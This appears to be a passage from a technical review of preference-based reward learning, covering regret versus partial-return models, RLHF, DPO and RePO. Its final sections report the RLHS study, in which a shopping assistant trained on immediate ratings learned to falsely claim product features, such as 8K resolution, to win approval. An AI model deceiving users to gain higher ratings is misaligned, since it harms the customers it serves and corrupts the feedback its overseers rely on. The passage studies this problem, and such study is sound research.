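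Closer agreement with a rule doesn't guarantee better learned rewards. People trained in partial return followed it much more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their judgements were worse. The likely reason is again that randomly chosen segments included too few early endings, a shortage that even perfect judges could not have made up for.

The evidence for training and questions comes from nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treat each judgement as independent, although each person made about 50, so the tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The groups may also have differed in ability, because in the first training experiment the researchers excluded 9 of 19 participants from each of the control and partial-return groups for poor comprehension or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The large effects of displaying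 the numbers and of training in partial return are probably real, but the smaller improvement from training in regret needs a larger study to confirm it.

### Could training distort what people report?

A judge who has learned to look only at the score so far may choose a path she thinks is worse. After the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. Many people therefore gave answers they didn't fully endorse, and an analyst who treats those answers as their preferences will be misled.

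Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their interventions leave a person's reward function unchanged and affect only how the person uses it to compare segments. On this view, a judgement is a measurement of the person's rewards. Someone can truthfully say that one path has the higher score so far while preferring the other, and an analyst who knows which question the person answered can still learn about those rewards.

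Another possible explanation is that training merely helped people remember the rewards. If so, the same group's judgements should have fitted both rules best. In the first training experiment, each group's judgements instead fitted its own rule best, which suggests that people changed how they judged.

The reply is convincing for the delivery task, but largely because the researchers had taught participants the rewards, and participants had no values of their own for the training to distort. The experiments don't show that people have a similar reward in mind when they judge a household robot, or that the training would leave that reward unchanged.

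Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues give reason for doubt in *Position*, citing sixty years of research in which people answered questions without having a real opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from cues in the context. They think this is common for the value judgements that matter most in AI alignment. If a judge forms her preference while answering, teaching her a rule may help create it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves compare collecting human feedback to survey design, and cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they thought their answers would train a system.

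A rule may also leave out something people value. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes older experiments in which people preferred payments that rose over time, even when the total was lower, and discomfort that eased over time. Some of them may have made a mistake, but others may value improvement for its own sake. Undiscounted partial return ignores the order of rewards. If judges are trained to add up the rewards, their answers will no longer show a preference for improvement, and the analyst will not know whether the training removed a mistake or a value.

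To test the objection, researchers would need a task people already care about, such as how a robot should tidy their kitchen. They could randomly assign people to training in partial return, training in regret or no training, and learn a reward from each group's answers with the matching model. If training changes only how people express their values, the three rewards should lead to similar behaviour. Large differences would mean that at least one rule had distorted people's answers or didn't match how they judged.

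All three models could miss the same value, so even if the groups agreed, the researchers would also need a measure that doesn't depend on the taught rule. They could let people live with robots trained on each reward, without saying which was which, and ask a week later which one they wanted to keep. They could also ask everyone, before and after the training, to compare complete tidying sessions. If chance plays no part in the task, all three rules rank complete sessions from the same starting point the same way, so learning one of them should not change these choices. If it did, the training would have changed more than how people judge short segments.

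Until someone runs such a test, giving judges better information seems safer than teaching them a rule. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges typical, unselected recordings of the system's current behaviour. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which a developer might hide the system's failures to get the answers it wants. Accurate recordings can still change people's judgements, but they do so by correcting beliefs about the system, and people remain free to decide what matters.

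## Language models: what fine-tuning on human comparisons learns

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually know even less about what happens next than the delivery van's judges did. They read a prompt or a conversation so far, then say which of two possible answers is better. Developers fit a scoring model to many such choices with the logistic rule, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the reference policy, the chatbot as it was before this training, to prevent it from producing odd text that happens to score well. Knox and colleagues list ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 among the systems trained this way.

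These annotators seldom see how a conversation continues after the answer they judge. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. *MUSIC* (2025) describes the most widely used datasets as mostly pairs of single answers, or pairs of conversations that differ only in the last turn.

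### One answer at a time

Suppose a user asks who won the football final, and is equally likely to mean soccer or American football. The chatbot can guess which sport the user means, or ask. A right answer is worth 10 points to the user and a wrong answer is worth 0. Having to reply to a question first subtracts 1 point.

| Reply | Expected reward in this turn | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 | 5 | −4 |
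| Ask | −1 | 9 | 0 |

If annotators judge by the reward in the turn, as the partial-return model assumes, the scoring model will score guessing 6 points higher than asking. A system that added up rewards over the whole conversation would still ask, because −1 followed by 10 totals 9, which is more than 5. But standard fine-tuning trains the chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer in each turn, as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision, since rewards in a task with many steps are meant to be added up. The comparisons can't justify it either, because judgements of single steps by partial return contain no information about the discount factor.

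Adding up the learned scores wouldn't solve the problem. Both answers in a comparison follow the same prompt, so a developer could add the same arbitrary amount to the score of every answer to that prompt without changing any predictions. The amount could differ between prompts, and a total over several turns would include all of these arbitrary amounts.

Knox and colleagues propose a different interpretation of the score, which leaves the program unchanged. If annotators consider where an answer leads, they judge by regret, and the fitted score approximates the optimal advantage. In the example, the score would be −4 for guessing and 0 for asking, so the highest-scoring reply is also the best one for the whole conversation. The developer doesn't need a discount factor, because the annotators have already taken the future into account.

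The choice between the partial-return and regret interpretations would matter if developers asked annotators to compare longer stretches of conversation. Knox (2023) points out in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* that with a discount factor of zero, the partial-return model "nonsensically ignores all actions after the first". The regret model would add up the advantages of all the answers in the stretch.

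### Do annotators look ahead?

This reading depends on a claim about annotators that Knox calls a hypothesis. The success of chatbots doesn't confirm that hypothesis, because developers would run the same program whichever rule annotators follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that one can derive the main fine-tuning method from either model.

There seems to be no published direct test of whether annotators judge replies by regret or by the reward in the turn. A study could ask annotators to compare a guess with a clarifying question, and tell half of them that the user will leave after this reply. That information should shift preference from the question to the guess if annotators go by regret, and have no effect if they go by the reward in the turn.

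The nearest evidence comes from Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspect that annotators who see only the next reply favour complete answers that presume too much over useful questions. To study the effect on training, they had language models write six clarifying questions for each of many factual queries, then ranked the questions in different ways. In one method, an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single answers, scored the questions. In another, simulated users replied to each question, and the researchers ranked the questions by how often the chatbot then gave the answer the user wanted. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the final answers matched the expected ones after training on each ranking.

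| Base model | No preference training | Ranked by reward model | Ranked by simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

If the reward model's scores had been accurate advantages, they would have been higher for questions that led to good answers, and the last two columns would be similar. But the reward model clearly helped only with Llama 2. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The reward model's developers used GPT-4 to rank the answers it learned from, so its failure may not be good evidence about people. Its training data may also have included few clarifying questions.

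Two other projects provide similar evidence. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes training that scores each answer by simulating the rest of the conversation, instead of using the usual next-turn reward. In a study with 201 judges, this raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports simulated five-turn chats in which optimising each reply separately produced acceptable replies but made the whole conversation worse. This couldn't happen if each reply were scored by its exact advantage, because the best reply in each turn would also be best for the conversation. But a language model played the user in those chats and rated one turn at a time, so the result shows what goes wrong when judges don't look ahead, but doesn't show whether human annotators look ahead.

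### Direct Preference Optimization

Many developers skip the separate scoring model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. It starts from the same goal of maximising the average score minus a penalty. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with score $r(x,y)$, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the trained policy to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that achieves this goal multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its score:

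$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can calculate it, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but solving for the score shows that this doesn't matter:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the logistic rule takes the difference. The developer can therefore use $\alpha \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score and fit the policy $\pi$ directly to the comparisons. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 2$, and the model assigns 80% probability to the annotator's choice. Contrastive preference learning for robot arms works the same way, but without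 a reference policy.

This derivation treats a whole answer as one action. A chatbot actually writes one token at a time, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again with each token as an action. The state $s$ is now the text so far, and adding the token $a$ always leads to the same next state $s'$. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\alpha \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s),$$

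where $V$ includes future penalties. The right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage. Over a complete answer the values in between cancel, which leaves the answer's total reward minus the value of the prompt, and the value of the prompt is the same for both answers. So DPO can represent any reward for individual tokens, up to potential-based shaping, as long as both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. Apart from a term for the reference policy, the numbers from which a language model computes its token probabilities act as action values.

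On this reading, a model that has learned only from comparisons of whole answers might locate mistakes within a single answer. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a summary of an online post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management one. The DPO scores dropped at the altered words and barely changed elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues present this result only as an early qualitative sign.

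A second test used the fact that, for an optimal policy, the most probable continuation is also the one with the highest reward once the penalty is subtracted. Rafailov and colleagues had a model keep the five most probable partial summaries as it wrote, instead of committing to one token at a time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's summaries beat the ones people had preferred 10–15% more often than before. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned scores.

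The scores measure only how an answer compares with alternatives. Averaged over the answers the reference policy would write, the log-ratio is zero before training and can only be negative afterwards. Developers often create the reference policy by training on the preferred answers, so DPO makes even those answers less probable on average. A falling score therefore doesn't mean annotators disliked the answer.

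### Tokens and turns

The token-by-token reading doesn't settle whether annotators look ahead. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the partial-return model and a regret model predict the same choices between complete answers to one prompt, as they did for complete van deliveries from one starting place. If nothing after the end of the answer matters, comparisons of this kind can't show which rule annotators follow.

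Knox and colleagues warn against confusing tokens with turns, since a chatbot interacts with a person only when it has finished its answer. The token-level and turn-level readings can be combined. If annotators consider where an answer leads, the total reward that DPO spreads over its tokens includes their estimate of how the rest of the conversation will go. A chatbot trained on their choices would then ask about the football final and learn which words make the question a good one. If annotators judge each answer only on its own, DPO will teach the chatbot to guess fluently instead of asking.

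### Regret-based Preference Optimization

A 2026 method models looking ahead explicitly. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Cho and colleagues, adapts the policy-labelled regret of the robot-arm experiments to text. They call the method Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote an answer. As before, the regret of a step is what the step itself loses plus what $\mu$ will lose afterwards, but all values now include the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The step's own loss is therefore $-\alpha \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ instead of $-\alpha \ln \pi^*$. The formula for the later loss doesn't change, because the reference policy enters the optimal value and the value under $\mu$ in the same way and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The result is

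$$-\text{regret} = \alpha\Big(\ln\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{l \ge 1} \gamma^l D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_l)\big)\Big).$$

The logarithm is DPO's score, and the sum is a penalty for how badly the writer will continue.

Suppose a solution to a maths problem starts by setting up the right equation. The reference policy does this 30% of the time and the optimal policy 60%, so with $\alpha = 1$ the first term is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The next step is a calculation that the optimal policy gets right 90% of the time. If the writer also gets it right 90% of the time, the penalty is zero. If the writer gets it right only half the time, the divergence is 0.51 and the score falls to 0.18, although the equation is the same.

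Kim and colleagues think that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how the solution will continue. An opening equation has earned no reward yet, so the partial-return model gives no reason to like it. They argue that a reader may prefer a different start if she expects this one to end badly. Some automatic labels also reflect how a solution is expected to continue. Developers often rate a step by letting a model finish the solution several times and counting the correct results. If six of eight attempts succeed, the rating of 0.75 estimates how likely that model is to reach a correct result from that step, even though developers usually treat it as a reward for the step itself.

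In practice, RePO uses the rest of the recorded answer as its one sample of how the writer continues. It adds to each token's log-ratio the average of $\ln(\pi/\mu)$ over the remaining tokens. When $\mu$ is unknown, a variant called RePO_det removes it from the formula by treating every recorded token as certain, as the robot-arm version with guessed labels does. The added averages give the end of an answer much more influence. In a 200-token answer, they give the last token's log-probability a total extra weight of about 5.9, the hundredth token's 0.7 and the first token's zero.

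### RePO's results

Kim and colleagues compared RePO with five other methods on two small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the human-preference tests, four models answered 16,000 queries, and GPT-5-mini rated the answers. The highest-rated answer to each query became the preferred one, and a random choice from the other three became the rejected one. For mathematics, a model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers treated correct solutions as preferred to incorrect ones in training.

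In the table, Arena-Hard is a test in which GPT-4.1 judges a model's answers, and GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems. KTO, the strongest competing method, learns from answers marked as good or bad. Its scoring curve comes from prospect theory, an account of choice that doesn't use regret.

| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, wins | 1.7 billion | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
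| Arena-Hard, wins | 4 billion | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K, correct | 1.7 billion | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K, correct | 4 billion | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| MATH, correct | 1.7 billion | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| MATH, correct | 4 billion | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO beat DPO in every row. It also won the most comparisons at both sizes on AlpacaEval 2, another test with a language model as judge. But KTO did better on Arena-Hard, and with the larger model it beat RePO on all five maths tests. The maths comparison also gave RePO an advantage, because Kim and colleagues searched for good training settings only for their own method and its variant. They chose a learning rate ten times that of the other methods.

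Knowing which policy wrote an answer made little difference. RePO_det, which ignores this information, came within five percentage points of RePO on the preference tests and slightly beat it on GSM8K. It also did well when Llama models learned from solutions written by another family of models. As with the robot arms, the extra weight on later steps may explain more of the gain than the policy labels, especially in mathematics, where the result usually comes at the end.

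Kim and colleagues also argue that regret has a useful built-in bias, because it makes an unfinished solution look worse than the same solution with its correct ending. They added about 30,000 pairs in which the rejected solution was the correct one with its ending cut off. With the smaller model, DPO's score on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. They conclude that RePO didn't need the extra pairs. However, in their main results they report 77.3% for DPO with the same model and without the extra pairs, which would make DPO's gain less than one point. There is a similar discrepancy for the larger model.

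None of these tests shows how people judge, because a language model and an answer checker supplied all the preferences. The main datasets also compared complete answers, which can be judged without looking ahead.

### Why keep regret when nothing is random?

Policy-labelled regret was meant to prevent likelihood mismatch, in which a learner attributes to chance what a bad policy caused. Adding a token to a text involves no chance, so Kim and colleagues accept in an appendix that this mismatch doesn't arise here, although their main text still gives it as a reason for using regret. The appendix instead justifies regret on the grounds that people judge by looking ahead and by comparing what happened with what could have happened. Regret explains why someone can prefer one unfinished piece of reasoning to another before either has produced a result.

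The psychological research cited for RePO shows that people imagine alternatives and futures, but it doesn't show that annotators combine the best possible continuation with the writer's likely one, as RePO's formula requires. So RePO, like the reinterpretation by Knox and colleagues, depends on an untested hypothesis about annotators. The claim that nothing is random also applies only to a single answer. In a conversation, the next turn depends on what the user says, which introduces chance.

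### Foresight and hindsight

If annotators do look ahead, the chatbot's score depends partly on their forecasts, so it can raise its score by making the future look better than it is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping assistant that sees a table of each product's features, which the customer can't see. The customer gets up to 1 point for buying a suitable product (less for overpaying), 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying an unsuitable product.

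Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest assistant tells her so, and she expects a utility of 0 from leaving without one. A dishonest assistant claims that a model has 8K, and she expects a utility of 0.8 from buying it. If she rates the conversation before the television arrives, she will prefer the dishonest assistant 69% of the time under the logistic rule. If she rates it afterwards, her preferences are the same, but she now knows that the television lacks 8K and that buying it was worth −1 to her, so she will prefer the honest assistant 73% of the time.

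Liang and colleagues call these foresight and hindsight feedback. They trained one assistant on judgements made at the end of the conversation, and a second on judgements made after simulating the customer's decision and its outcome. A language model made the judgements in both cases. As the first assistant's training went on, satisfaction kept rising while the customers' true score fell below zero.

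They then tested both assistants on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, talked to one of the assistants and decided whether to buy. All participants rated the service immediately, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret in the everyday sense.

| Result | Trained on foresight | Trained on hindsight |
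|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing, yet at the end of the conversation they rated it as highly as customers of the second rated theirs. Those ratings had no significant correlation with how well the first assistant's customers had done. The assistants also differed outside shopping. On a general test of factual truthfulness, the assistant trained on hindsight improved from 0.44 to 0.50, while the other fell to 0.43.

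This is strong evidence that foresight feedback can reward answers that only look useful. The size of the effect may be specific to this shop, where the customer had one requirement and no other way to check it. The simulated judge may also have been easier to fool than a person, though the participants' first ratings suggest that people were fooled too.

### Sound values, wrong forecasts

The judge who believed that the robot's grid wraps around also had sound values and a wrong forecast, but her mistake didn't depend on how the robot behaved. The shopping assistant causes its customers' mistakes, and further training makes it better at causing them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because each one rewards the assistant for the most convincing false promise.

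Marklund and Van Roy proposed learning the rewards and the judge's forecast separately, then discarding the forecast. This requires comparisons that can distinguish the two. When every segment is a single answer, the annotator's choice depends only on the sum of reward and forecast, so a developer can't tell an answer that helps from one the annotator only expects to help. Hindsight feedback extends the segment to include the outcome, which leaves little to forecast. The choice between partial return and regret then also matters less, as it does with complete answers, unless the outcome depends on chance.

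The simulated outcomes needn't be perfect. Liang and colleagues don't give the simulator the assistant's claims, so its errors don't depend on them and the assistant can't gain by influencing the simulator. Training with a biased simulator will still lead the assistant to give bad advice, but not to deceive. Hindsight also makes lucky advice look good, as when the assistant recommends a lottery ticket that wins. Judging advice by the average of many simulated outcomes would correct this, as the luck-free version of regret did for the van's judges.

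Some outcomes, such as those of career advice or advice about a chronic illness, are too distant to simulate well, so developers have to rely on forecasts. They can still give annotators the facts that the chatbot has. The shopping assistant's false promises worked because only the assistant had the table of features. An annotator with the same table would have known that the television lacked 8K and could have rated the answer lower without waiting for the delivery.
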